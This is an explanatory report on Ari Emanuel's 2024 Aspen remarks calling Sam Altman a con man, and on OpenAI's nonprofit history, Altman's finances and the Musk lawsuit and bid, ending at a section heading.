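# Ari Emanuel's June 2024 remarks on Sam Altman and AI at the Aspen Ideas Festival

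## What did Ari Emanuel say about Sam Altman at Aspen, and who answered?

On Friday 28 June 2024, the Hollywood executive Ari Emanuel told an audience in Aspen, Colorado, that Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, was "a con man". Emanuel added that he did not know why anyone would trust "these people". He was answering a question about AI during an interview about his own career. In the same answer, he repeated a warning he had heard from Elon Musk, but said that the world needed AI and asked for "guardrails" around it.

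Emanuel started out as a talent agent, founded the Endeavor agency in 1995 and built it into a sports and entertainment group. The Aspen Ideas Festival's biography, *Ariel Emanuel*, lists him as chief executive of both Endeavor and TKO Group Holdings, the parent of the UFC fighting league and the wrestling company WWE. WNYC's *Ari Emanuel on Donald Trump, Elon Musk, and Mixing Business with Politics* gives his more recent title, executive chairman of WME, Endeavor's talent agency. Altman runs OpenAI, which released ChatGPT in 2022. He and Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, were co-chairs of OpenAI when it began as a nonprofit in 2015. Musk left in 2018, and the two have fought in public since.

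The Aspen Ideas Festival is the main summer event of the Aspen Institute, a nonprofit that holds public discussions. According to the Aspen Institute (2024), the 2024 festival was the twentieth and had more than 300 speakers. Tina Brown, the founding editor of The Daily Beast, was its guest curator and interviewed Emanuel.

OpenAI's stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *Hollywood tycoon Ari Emanuel blasts OpenAI’s Sam Altman after Elon Musk scared* (Hetzner, 2024), a report for Fortune, defines it more loosely as a machine powerful enough to think and reason like a human. To pursue that goal, OpenAI had by June 2024 adopted a "capped-profit" structure, in which a nonprofit board governed a for-profit company and investors could earn only a limited return. According to Business Insider India's *One of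 the most powerful men in entertainment just called OpenAI's Sam* (2024), this structure was meant to ensure that OpenAI put the benefit of humanity ahead of profit as it worked towards AGI. Altman held no direct equity in the company. Emanuel's complaint about money concerns this arrangement.

### The session

Aspen Ideas Festival's *2024 Schedule* (2024) lists the interview, titled "King of the Deal", in the McNulty Room of the Doerr-Hosier Center from 12:30 to 1:20 p.m. In Aspen Ideas Festival's *King of the Deal* (2024), the organisers said it would cover leadership, partnerships and the entertainment industry's next big bets, but did not mention AI. The room was full. A report that AllSides' *CEO Ariel Emanuel in conversation at Aspen Ideas Festival* (2024) listed the next day opens with Emanuel boasting that he supplies content and charges as much as he can for it. The reporter added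 that nobody who had come to see the real-life Ari Gold, the agent in the television comedy *Entourage*, left disappointed.

Brown brought up AI. According to Business Insider India, she asked Emanuel what he thought of the technology and of the reassurances that innovators such as Altman give about it. Altman had offered such reassurances on another festival stage two days earlier.

A recording may exist. Aspen Journalism (2024), a local news organisation, said that most of the year's sessions were available as video, through the festival's app or online. However, the festival's web page for "King of the Deal" has neither a video nor a transcript, so Emanuel's wording comes from reporters, who tidied it a little. Business Insider India kept a stumble ("I think he's — he's a con man") that Hetzner removed, and their versions of his sentence about innovation differ by a few small words. The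 differences don't change the meaning, and quotations from the session are reliable for phrases, but no interpretation should depend heavily on a single word.

### The answer, point by point

Emanuel began by calling Musk a friend and saying that they disagreed about many things but agreed about the risks of AI. "If he's nervous, then we should be nervous," he told Brown, and immediately added that there should be guardrails. This is an appeal to authority, and it has some force because Emanuel's support for Musk is more credible given how often they disagree. In the remarks reporters quoted, Emanuel did not explain what Musk knows about AI that should make everyone else share his worry.

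Emanuel said Musk had once told him to think about his relationship with his dogs, and then said, "You're the dog to the AI." Emanuel said that this had scared him, and that he did not want to be a dog. The comparison makes sense only for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, because a machine that merely matched people would not be to them what an owner is to a pet. Hetzner also linked the anecdote to superintelligence, citing it alongside the fear of Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known AI researchers, that companies would not stop at AGI. Emanuel did not say which part of a dog's life troubled him. It was probably not cruelty, since he was talking about his own dogs. More likely, it was that a dog decides almost nothing about how it lives, however well its owner treats it.

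Then he turned to Altman. The fullest version of the charge is Hetzner's: after "con man" came "Elon gave him a lot of money", then the complaint that OpenAI "was supposed to be a nonprofit", and then that "now he's making a lot of money". Business Insider India reported the nonprofit and the money-making and left out Musk's gift. The omission matters to what "con man" means here. With the gift in place the accusation has a victim: Musk paid for one kind of organisation and Altman turned it into another. Without it, the accusation is a more general one of hypocrisy. (Whether either version fits the record is a separate matter.)

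Emanuel made a similar accusation against President Biden in the same hour. He complained that Biden had said he would serve one term and was now running for a second, which he called the "first bit of malarkey". In both cases, he accused a man of announcing a purpose, gathering support because of it and later doing something else. So "con man" seems to be Emanuel's strong term for someone who breaks a promise. In neither report did he accuse Altman of a crime, or describe a particular false statement and the person who relied on it.

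Emanuel extended his distrust from Altman to a wider group, saying "I don't know why I would trust him" and then "I don't know why we would trust these people." Business Insider India paraphrased him as saying that people like Altman were very intelligent. But he had "thought about a whole host of stuff that's bad", and he did not believe that anyone had "done the calculation" and found that AI's good would outweigh its harm. This objection is different from the one about the nonprofit, since even an entirely honest executive could have failed to do that calculation, but Emanuel ran the two together. He did not list the bad things he had thought of, and the reports contain only two hints of them, the dog and a question about purpose.

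That question was "What is society going to be like in that world when there's no purpose?" Hetzner printed it directly after Emanuel's sentence about needing rails. Business Insider India's longer quotation shows that Emanuel followed that sentence with a remark about government, so the question came elsewhere in his answer, and whatever he had just said about "that world" is missing. He may have meant a world in which machines do most of the work, a common worry that would fit his words, but the quotation doesn't confirm this.

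Emanuel said that he did not want to stifle innovation, that "we need AI", and that "we have to have the rails around it". He was grudging about government involvement, saying that many people in Silicon Valley dislike it and conceding that "it's not like the government's performed great in that area". Still, he said, the technology called for "really long thought about what can and can't happen". Business Insider India summarised this as a statement that government regulation will be necessary. The summary is fair, though "necessary" is the reporter's word and Emanuel's own statement included the concession about government's record. He named no law, agency or rule, and did not specify what AI should or should not be free to do.

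Emanuel's quoted remarks express distrust of AI leaders but stop short of arguing that a few unelected company heads are making decisions for everyone. He came near that argument. Brown had asked about innovators in the plural, so "these people" most likely means the leaders of AI companies as a class, and a demand for outside rails implies that those leaders should not set the limits alone. But in the quoted remarks he did not say how few such people there are, whom they answer to, or whether more trustworthy executives would remove the problem. His one concrete reason for suspicion, the nonprofit that came to make money, applies to OpenAI and not to its competitors generally. Hetzner's own commentary came closer to the argument about power, describing how much was riding on Altman's ability to make the responsible decision.

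### Two reports of one answer

Business Insider published the story within hours. Its Indian edition is timestamped 9:16 a.m. on 29 June, Indian time, when it was still Friday evening in Colorado. Hetzner's report for Fortune followed on Monday 1 July. The two reports overlap less than one would expect from accounts of a single short answer.

| What Emanuel said | Business Insider India | Hetzner |
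| --- | --- | --- |
| Musk is nervous, so we should be | Yes | No |
| People will be as dogs to AI | No | Yes |
| Altman is a "con man" | Yes | Yes |
| Musk gave Altman a lot of money | No | Yes |
| A nonprofit at first, now making money | Yes | Yes |
| No reason to trust "these people" | Yes | Yes |
| Doubt that anyone has done "the calculation" | Yes | Yes |
| AI is needed, with rails | Yes | Yes |
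| Government's part, and its poor record | Yes | No |
| A society without purpose | No | Yes |

Fortune reported that Musk's picture of the future frightened Emanuel but not that he wanted the government involved, while Business Insider reported his call for regulation but left out the dogs. The accounts also differ on whom Emanuel was addressing when he said "you've done the calculation". Business Insider India took "you" to mean innovators in general. Hetzner took it to mean Altman, and wrote that Emanuel thought Altman had not done enough to prove that the technology posed no long-term threat to society. Either reading is possible, since Brown had asked about both innovators and Altman. Hetzner's reading makes the remark more personal and adds a standard of proof that is not in Emanuel's quoted words.

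The two reporters gave different context for the complaint about money. Business Insider India noted that Altman had no direct equity in OpenAI, which seems to weaken the charge. Hetzner cited Bloomberg's estimate that Altman was worth $2 billion. That seems to support the charge, but the figure covers his whole fortune, and Hetzner did not say how much of it, if any, came from OpenAI. Hetzner also cited legal filings showing that Musk had contributed more than $44 million to OpenAI between 2016 and September 2020.

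Most of the supporting material in the Fortune report is likewise Hetzner's. Hetzner recalled that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, had in May accused Altman of withholding information from the board and sometimes lying to it, and that Jan Leike, a safety researcher, had left the company after accusing Altman of breaking a promise about resources. Hetzner also cited Jack Dorsey, a founder of Twitter, as someone who was worried, and wrote that all of this had given Emanuel pause. But Emanuel doesn't mention Toner, Leike or Dorsey in any of the quotations, so it would be a mistake to attribute Hetzner's case to him. Hetzner also told readers that Musk had sat briefly on Endeavor's board and that generative AI, such as OpenAI's video generator Sora, could hurt Emanuel's business, while Business Insider India described Emanuel's connection to Musk only with the word "friend".

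The main news from the session was Emanuel's criticism of Biden, not either of these reports. The evening before, Biden had repeatedly lost his thread in his debate with Donald Trump, which the festival showed in the same McNulty Room where Emanuel sat down with Brown. Emanuel, a prominent Democratic donor, was furious. Wulfsohn (2024), in *Hollywood megadonor Ari Emanuel torches Biden, says donors are moving money downballot*, reported for Fox News Emanuel's complaint that the Founding Fathers had set a minimum age for presidents but no maximum. In the longer passages that Fox News (2024) printed, Emanuel asked the audience whether they would want Biden or Trump to drive from Beverly Hills to Malibu at night. If the answer was neither, he said, then neither man could run the country. The audience applauded. He also said that big donors had told him they were moving their money to congressional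 races.

These remarks were reported much more widely than the ones about AI. The Art Newspaper (2024) picked them up from The Hollywood Reporter on 8 July because Endeavor had bought a majority stake in the company behind the Frieze art fairs. Semafor quoted his verdict on the Democrats' position ("We are in fuck city") in a later story about donors in revolt. Neither Fox News nor The Art Newspaper reported the exchange about Altman. A Hollywood chief executive calling the head of OpenAI a con man might have led coverage of the session in any other week, but that Friday it competed with news of a presidential campaign in crisis.

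### Who answered

OpenAI did not answer Emanuel's remarks. A spokesperson had not responded when Business Insider published its story, but that means little because it was Friday evening. The company also did not answer a request from Fortune, which published Hetzner's report on Monday afternoon, three days after the session. Companies often ignore insults from outside their industry, so the silence doesn't show that OpenAI accepted the charge or had no answer to it.

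The closest thing to Altman's side of the exchange is his own appearance at the festival, which came before Emanuel's remarks. On Wednesday 26 June, he and Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb and a close friend, spoke with the NBC anchor Lester Holt. "We need to learn how to make safe technology," Altman said, in a remark that Business Insider India quoted alongside Emanuel's. He said that building safe products would take "an ongoing dialogue with society". According to Aspen Journalism, Holt began with the dangers of AI and asked how one teaches values to a computer. Altman replied that the hardest part would be getting society to agree on which values to teach. The reporter thought Altman had badly frightened many in the tent by seeming to treat AI as an accomplished fact, and noted that neither guest opposed regulation in principle.

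Emanuel's and Altman's positions were closer than the insult suggests. Both wanted AI to go ahead, and both said that its makers should not set the terms alone. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told another session of the festival that safety regulation would be needed, citing cars as a precedent. Emanuel's picture of a Silicon Valley hostile to government therefore did not match what at least two of its executives were saying in Aspen that week. But executives risk little by endorsing regulation on a stage, and Emanuel's complaint was that he did not believe what such people say.

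Emanuel and Altman were further apart on how to weigh AI's benefits against its harms. Holt reminded Altman of his earlier prediction that AI would create $100 trillion of new wealth, and Altman said growth of 7% a year could achieve that. This was an estimate of the benefits, and Aspen Journalism reported no matching estimate of the harms.

Altman had also already conceded part of Emanuel's point. Hetzner recalled that a year earlier Altman had said people should not trust any one AI company or chief executive without evidence that they deserved it. By that standard, Emanuel was entitled to ask for evidence, and the dispute would be over whether OpenAI had supplied any.

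No direct reply from Altman to Emanuel has come to light, either from that summer or from the following February, when Emanuel backed a Musk-led bid for the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. TheWrap's *Ari Emanuel Slams Sam Altman as ‘Phony’ for ‘Cheating’ OpenAI’s Original Mission* reported that Emanuel attacked Altman again at that time. But Altman did respond to the bid. Fortune (2025) reported that he turned down the $97.4 billion, jokingly offered to buy Twitter for a tenth of that amount, and said of Musk, "I feel for the guy."

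## Was his charge against Altman and OpenAI accurate?

Most of what Emanuel said about OpenAI's history was true, but it does not prove that Altman is a con man. Musk gave OpenAI tens of millions of dollars, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later built a very large business. In June 2024 there was little evidence that this business was making Altman rich. His stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI have since raised harder questions about whether he benefits from it. Former colleagues have repeatedly accused him of dishonesty. No court has decided whether he deceived Musk.

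### Musk's money

Emanuel's claim that "Elon gave him a lot of money" is right about the amount, but Musk gave the money to OpenAI, not to Altman. Sources differ on the total. The legal filings that Hetzner cited put it above $44 million, and Eslinger (2026), in *OpenAI Can't Ax Musk's Fraud Claim Over For-Profit Plan*, gave $45 million. Musk testified in 2026 that he had contributed $38 million "in strict monetary terms," according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. His wording suggests that the higher totals include some non-cash help.

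Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI also uses the lower figure and says the nonprofit spent the $38 million "exactly as intended", though this is a defendant's account of its own conduct. Still, Musk's case was mainly about what OpenAI later became. Emanuel's "him" also wrongly suggests that the money went to Altman personally.

The dates of Musk's contributions matter more than the total, because OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in March 2019. If the filings are accurate and Musk contributed until September 2020, he was still giving eighteen months after that announcement. It is hard to argue that he made those last contributions believing OpenAI had no for-profit company. The earlier gifts, which he made while OpenAI was purely a nonprofit, could support Emanuel's accusation.

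### The nonprofit

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so it had no shareholders. In 2019 it set up the capped-profit company, whose first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI said it needed billions of dollars for computing power, more than it could expect from donors. Hetzner noted that Altman has also said the company needed to offer equity partly to attract and keep staff.

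Emanuel was right that OpenAI was "supposed to be a nonprofit", but he left out that the nonprofit's board still controlled the company when he spoke. The board used that control to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but the board was too weak to stop employees and investors from getting him reinstated within five days.

Three months after the Aspen interview, OpenAI was considering becoming a for-profit benefit corporation and giving its nonprofit a minority stake, according to a Reuters report relayed by Fortune (2024). That change would have made Emanuel's complaint much stronger. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI partly retreated and said that the nonprofit would keep control. It completed the restructuring that October, turning the business into a public benefit corporation and replacing the capped returns with ordinary shares. *Musk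 drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026) reported that the new form made it easier to raise capital and opened the way to a stock market listing. *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (Revell, 2026) reported that Altman had put the listing on hold, saying that safety should come first.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business and owns 22.5% of it, slightly less than Microsoft does. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, which would make the foundation's stake worth about $192 billion. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in spring 2026, Altman put the stake at more than $200 billion and said he could not have got that much into a nonprofit any other way, according to *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*.

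This is a good answer to the charge that Altman looted a charity, since the charity is now one of the richest in the world, but a weaker answer to the charge that he changed its purpose. A donor who wanted AI research free of commercial pressure did not get it, however much the foundation's shares are worth. Altman replies that the foundation will restrain the business. He told Vanity Fair in September 2026 that the nonprofit would still govern OpenAI after a listing and that the mission would take priority if it conflicted with returns (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). Public shareholders have not yet tested that promise.

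### Altman's money

The claim that Altman was "making a lot of money" was the weakest part of the charge in June 2024. He was rich, but the known sources of his wealth were investments in other companies. Fortune (2025) listed some of them: $375 million in Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion startup; $180 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing; an early investment in Reddit; and $100,000 in Airbnb in 2008. He made some of these investments before OpenAI existed and others while he worked there.

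OpenAI itself has paid Altman little. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, reported that he had no equity and a salary of $76,000. OpenAI's employees have profited far more directly from the company's restructuring than he has.

That nearly changed in September 2024, when the board discussed giving Altman equity. Press reports mentioned a 7% stake, which would have been worth $10.5 billion at the $150 billion valuation OpenAI was then seeking. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said the directors had neither reached a decision nor discussed specific figures (Fortune, 2024). Altman and the chief financial officer told staff that investors were worried about Altman having no stake, presumably because they wanted his interests tied to theirs.

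Two years later Altman still had no direct equity. In the Vanity Fair interview he mentioned only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment in Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run. He called his decision to go without shares a mistake and, "weirdly", a "trust-destroying thing", explaining that most people do not think about the world that way. When the interviewer asked whether he did the job for power, he said that "would be closer to true", then described wanting interesting work and a lasting mark.

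A better version of Emanuel's point is that Altman could profit from OpenAI without owning it. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) described a court document, made public at the trial, that listed his holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The largest at the end of 2025 were in Helion ($1.7 billion), the payments company Stripe ($633 million) and Retro ($258 million). Forbes estimated his fortune at $4 billion, so more than half of it was in the nine companies.

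OpenAI made two of the deals in 2024. It signed a content partnership with Reddit in May, a month before Emanuel spoke and soon after Reddit's stock market debut, when Altman's holdings were worth more than $600 million. He said the board had to approve the final terms. OpenAI also signed its first agreement with Helion that year. Altman testified that he had asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion in late 2022 and had vouched for it as a good deal, but said he was "recused from it on both sides" when the agreement was made.

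Altman's recusal counters the accusation that he approved deals with himself, but he still has a financial interest in them. Helion has no revenue, so its value depends on investors' expectations, which a commitment from a customer as large as OpenAI could plausibly raise. According to GeekWire, Musk's lawyer argued that Altman used his position to increase the value of his investments. The figures don't establish this, because they show what his stakes were worth but not how much of the gain came from OpenAI.

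Musk is not the only one to raise the concern. Business Today (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that some of the directors who removed Altman in 2023 felt they knew too little about his investments to assess how he might gain from OpenAI's deals. A later board tightened its conflict-of-interest rules but never published the details. In May 2026 ten Republican state attorneys general asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to scrutinise OpenAI's documents, and a House committee asked Altman about OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies. These requests sought information and made no findings against him.

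### Whether Altman can be trusted

Emanuel cited only the nonprofit and the money as evidence for his distrust, but he could have cited more. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, it said that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave unless he returned. Their support is some evidence in his favor, since they had worked with him, though many also owned equity that could lose value if he left.

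Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, gave examples on a podcast in May 2024. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes several times. Her claims are specific and she was in a position to know, but she was also defending her own decision.

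The main defence available at the time was a review that OpenAI's new board had commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the review, Altman's dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the company's finances, and his conduct "did not mandate removal". This is not a finding that he had been candid, and it is consistent with the view that the old board had reason to distrust him and handled the matter badly.

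Jan Leike's complaint is stronger evidence about OpenAI's priorities than about Altman's honesty. Leike had led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and the company had promised that work a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. If OpenAI failed to deliver the promised computing power, it broke a commitment, but the promise may have been sincere when the company made it.

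More evidence came out in April 2026, when The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" The two reporters discussed it on a Lawfare podcast, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), people close to Altman had privately questioned whether he could be trusted to lead the company or the technology. The investigation drew on memos by OpenAI staff, including Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, which Farrow and Marantz described as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

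The memos matter because both men worked closely with Altman and wrote for colleagues, not for the press. But both now run competitors of OpenAI (Amodei runs Anthropic), and the conduct described is alleged, not proven. The investigation makes it harder to treat the 2023 dismissal as one board's overreaction.

At the trial, Musk's lawyers questioned Altman about this history, citing testimony from Toner, Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman answered, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar. "I have heard people say that," Altman said, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported.

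### What the court decided

Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, for breach of contract. He withdrew that suit in June, a day before a judge was due to consider dismissing it, according to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Drops Lawsuit Against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Musk therefore had no case pending when Emanuel spoke in Aspen less than three weeks later. He filed Musk v. Altman in federal court on 5 August 2024, and by November his complaint contained 26 claims.

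At a hearing in January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said that a jury must decide whether Altman had promised Musk that OpenAI would not convert to a for-profit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026). She told the parties there was "plenty of evidence" to put to a jury, Eslinger reported. A week later she refused to throw out the claims of fraud, constructive fraud, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026). Her ruling meant that a reasonable jury could side with Musk on those claims, but she did not decide whether it should.

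No jury considered fraud, because Musk dropped both fraud claims on the eve of the trial. He said he wanted to streamline the case. *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI* (2026), a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog about AI lawsuits, suggested that he also had less to gain from the claims. He had stopped asking for compensation for himself, and the judge had ruled that he therefore could not seek punitive damages. It would be wrong to treat the withdrawal as an admission that he could not prove fraud.

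Musk's two claims at trial in Oakland were breach of charitable trust, which means misusing assets given for a charitable purpose, and unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping a benefit. He wanted as much as $134 billion paid to OpenAI's charitable arm, the removal of Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and a return to nonprofit status. The defendants denied wrongdoing and called his claims baseless harassment, Mekelburg and Burnson reported. OpenAI's other co-founders said Musk had known of the for-profit plans all along, according to PBS. A lawyer for Microsoft, also a defendant, argued that Musk had objected only after ChatGPT succeeded.

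On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that the jury stopped at the first question on the verdict form. ForkLog's *Musk Loses Legal Battle Against Sam Altman and OpenAI*, citing NBC News, gave 5 August 2021 as one of the cut-off dates, exactly three years before Musk filed the federal suit.

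The court therefore decided only when Musk should have sued. It did not rule on whether Altman had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, whether the restructuring betrayed a charitable trust, or whether anyone profited unfairly. The verdict does not settle whether Altman was honest, but it does undercut one version of Emanuel's story, in which Musk could not have seen what was happening until recently.

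The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. No appeal ruling has come to light. Even if Musk wins, the appeal might not settle the main question, because according to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, an appeal court will probably consider only a narrow legal point, such as when a reasonable person would have understood that OpenAI had changed.

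### Broken promises and fraud

A broken promise is generally fraud only if the person who made it never meant to keep it and used it to get something from someone who relied on it and lost out. In ordinary speech, "con man" is looser, but it still implies that the deception was planned.

The closest thing to evidence of a plan is from late 2017. In emails that came out in the litigation, Musk told OpenAI's leaders in September that he would stop funding them until they committed to staying a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Two months later, Brockman wrote in his private journal that saying they were committed to the nonprofit would be a lie if they became a benefit corporation within three months. OpenAI has said that Musk's lawyers took the journal out of context.

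These documents explain why the judge wanted a jury to hear the fraud claim, but they don't settle what Altman intended. The journal was Brockman's, and Altman may have meant his email when he wrote it. The capped-profit company came eighteen months later, not three. OpenAI has also said that Musk wanted a for-profit company in 2017, with majority ownership and control for himself. If so, he objected less to profit than to who would be in charge, which makes it harder to see him as the victim of a con.

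If Toner's account and the staff memos are accurate, Altman misled his board and colleagues, which is a good reason not to rely on his unsupported word. But the account and memos concern different statements, made to different people, and do not show that he took Musk's money under a promise he intended to break.

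## How do Emanuel's ties to Musk and his own business bear on his view?

When Emanuel called Altman a con man, he had been Musk's friend and business associate for years, so his opinion was not independent of Musk's. That is a good reason to check his claims, but it doesn't make them false. The clearest signs that he had taken Musk's side came later. He backed Musk's bid for OpenAI in February 2025, and by April 2026 his agency was sending out press releases for Musk's lawyer. It is harder to tell how his business interests bear on his view, because AI could hurt him as an agent and enrich him as an owner of live events.

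### What tied him to Musk in June 2024

Emanuel traces his friendship with Musk to buying an electric car from him. In All-In's *Ari Emanuel on the Future of Entertainment*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, he said he had swapped his Ferrari for a Prius after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and had not much liked the Prius. When he read that Musk was launching an electric car, he phoned him and bought what he thinks was the eleventh one.

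Hetzner reported that Musk later sat briefly on Endeavor's board and that Emanuel once hosted him in Greece. In the Semafor report *OpenAI goes after Ari Emanuel's WME in Musk legal drama*, Jones (2026) described Emanuel as a longtime investor and associate of Musk who had played a role in Musk's takeover of Twitter. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Emanuel texted Musk an offer to have Endeavor run Twitter for a $100 million fee. Endeavor would cut costs, improve the culture and deal with advertisers. Musk turned the offer down, and the two stayed friends.

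Emanuel told the Aspen audience that Musk was a friend. But in the remarks that reporters quoted, he did not mention that Musk had founded xAI, a competitor of OpenAI, the year before. The omission matters because Emanuel was asking people to be nervous on the grounds that Musk was, and Musk stood to gain if customers and engineers lost faith in Altman. Musk had been warning about AI for years before xAI existed, so competition can't explain all of his fear, but it did give him a reason to criticize Altman in particular.

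The friendship also limits how much Emanuel's remarks add to the evidence. The comparison with dogs came from Musk, the grievance about the donation was Musk's, and in the quoted remarks Emanuel described no dealings of his own with Altman. His view is therefore mostly not independent of Musk's. This matters a good deal for "con man", which is a judgement of character, but hardly matters for claims that anyone can check, such as whether OpenAI began as a nonprofit.

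The timing counts in Emanuel's favour. He spoke more than seven months before the bid, when Musk had just dropped his first lawsuit, and no report has linked him to any plan to take over OpenAI at that point. He may, however, have had money in xAI by then, since Jones did not say which investments made him a "longtime investor". Emanuel may also have joined the bid because he already thought Altman was a con man.

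### The bid of February 2025

On 10 February 2025, a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. Fortune (2025), citing The Wall Street Journal, listed the backers as xAI, the investment firms Valor Equity Partners, Baron Capital, Atreides Management, Vy Capital and 8VC, and Emanuel through his investment fund. The amount Emanuel pledged is not publicly known.

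The bidders' purpose was not entirely clear. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said they wanted to return OpenAI to its original mission as a nonprofit research lab, according to O'Brien's 2025 AP report, *Elon Musk-led group proposes buying OpenAI for $97.4 billion*. The Journal reported that xAI might merge with OpenAI after a deal. At a live recording of Freakonomics Radio on Thursday, Emanuel said the group wanted to buy the charity's majority share of the for-profit business ("call it 51%"), not the charity itself, and that the charity would get the $97.4 billion, TheWrap reported.

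On those terms the charity would have become very rich and lost control of OpenAI. That probably would not have fixed the problem Emanuel raised in Aspen, that OpenAI was "supposed to be a nonprofit", unless the buyers gave up the profits.

His case for the sale was mainly about price. Altman was planning a conversion in which the charity would give up control of the business in return for some payment, and Emanuel objected that Altman would be setting that payment from "both sides of the negotiating table". He argued that the charity was already doing badly. In 2022, he said, OpenAI had revenue of $200 million and the charity received $44,485. In 2023, he said, revenue was $1.6 billion and the charity received $5 million. If his figures were right, the charity received about 2 cents for every $100 of revenue in 2022 and about 31 cents in 2023.

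Both revenue figures look too high. Reuters reported in December 2022 that OpenAI expected $200 million in revenue in 2023, so Emanuel seems to have used the 2023 forecast as the figure for 2022. ChatGPT came out only on 30 November 2022, which makes $200 million for that year implausible. The $1.6 billion matches the annualised revenue The Information reported for OpenAI at the end of 2023, meaning recent sales projected over twelve months. Because OpenAI was growing so fast, its revenue for the calendar year would have been lower. The charity's $44,485 is so exact that Emanuel probably took it from a tax return. If so, it would be the charity's income from all sources, not a payment from the business.

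The comparison would fail even with better numbers. The charity's share came only after the investors' capped returns, and OpenAI was losing money in both years, so it had no profits to pass on. A young company with heavy costs would probably pay the charity little, whether or not its chief executive is honest.

Emanuel had a stronger case about the negotiation. Altman ran the business and sat on the nonprofit's board, so there was a real risk that the charity would sell its control too cheaply. In a podcast interview, *Emergency pod*, the nonprofit law expert Rose Chan Loui said that most people saw Musk's bid as "a game of chess", meant to push OpenAI towards paying the charity something near $100 billion. If so, the offer could help the charity even if OpenAI refused it.

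The price was not obviously low. If the $97.4 billion offer was for 51% of the business, it valued the whole at about $191 billion, more than the $150 billion valuation OpenAI had sought the previous September. But the 51% was Emanuel's approximation, and the capped-profit structure gave the charity no fixed percentage. In hindsight, the charity did better by refusing, because it kept control of the business and a stake later worth roughly twice the Musk group's offer, though the offer was in cash and the stake is in shares.

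The exchange of insults that week was mostly between Altman and Musk. On Tuesday, the day after the offer, Altman said that Musk operated from a "position of insecurity" and told Bloomberg that he wished Musk would compete by making a better product. He also suggested that Musk was unhappy. Emanuel answered that remark on Thursday as if speaking to Altman, saying, "Elon is unhappy because you're phony". He added that Altman was trying to get away with cheating the charity and its original mission.

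This was close to what he had said in Aspen in June 2024, when he was repeating his friend Musk's complaint. It deserves more scepticism, because by February 2025 Emanuel was a bidder attacking Altman, who had refused to sell.

On Wednesday Musk's lawyers had told a California court that he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI's board halted the conversion and preserved the charity's mission. The board unanimously rejected the bid on Friday. Its chair, Bret Taylor, called the offer Musk's "latest attempt to disrupt his competition" (Fortune, 2025).

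The bid continued to cause trouble for Musk in his lawsuit. In July 2025 the court ruled that OpenAI could seek evidence about the bid because it might be inconsistent with Musk's legal theories, Quartz reported. During the trial, Musk's lawyers failed to object to a document while he was under cross-examination, which opened the way to more evidence about the offer. The judge paused the trial over the issue on 30 April 2026, according to *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026). Emanuel had the same difficulty as Musk, since both men objected to OpenAI's turn towards profit and both tried to buy its for-profit arm.

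### OpenAI's letter to WME

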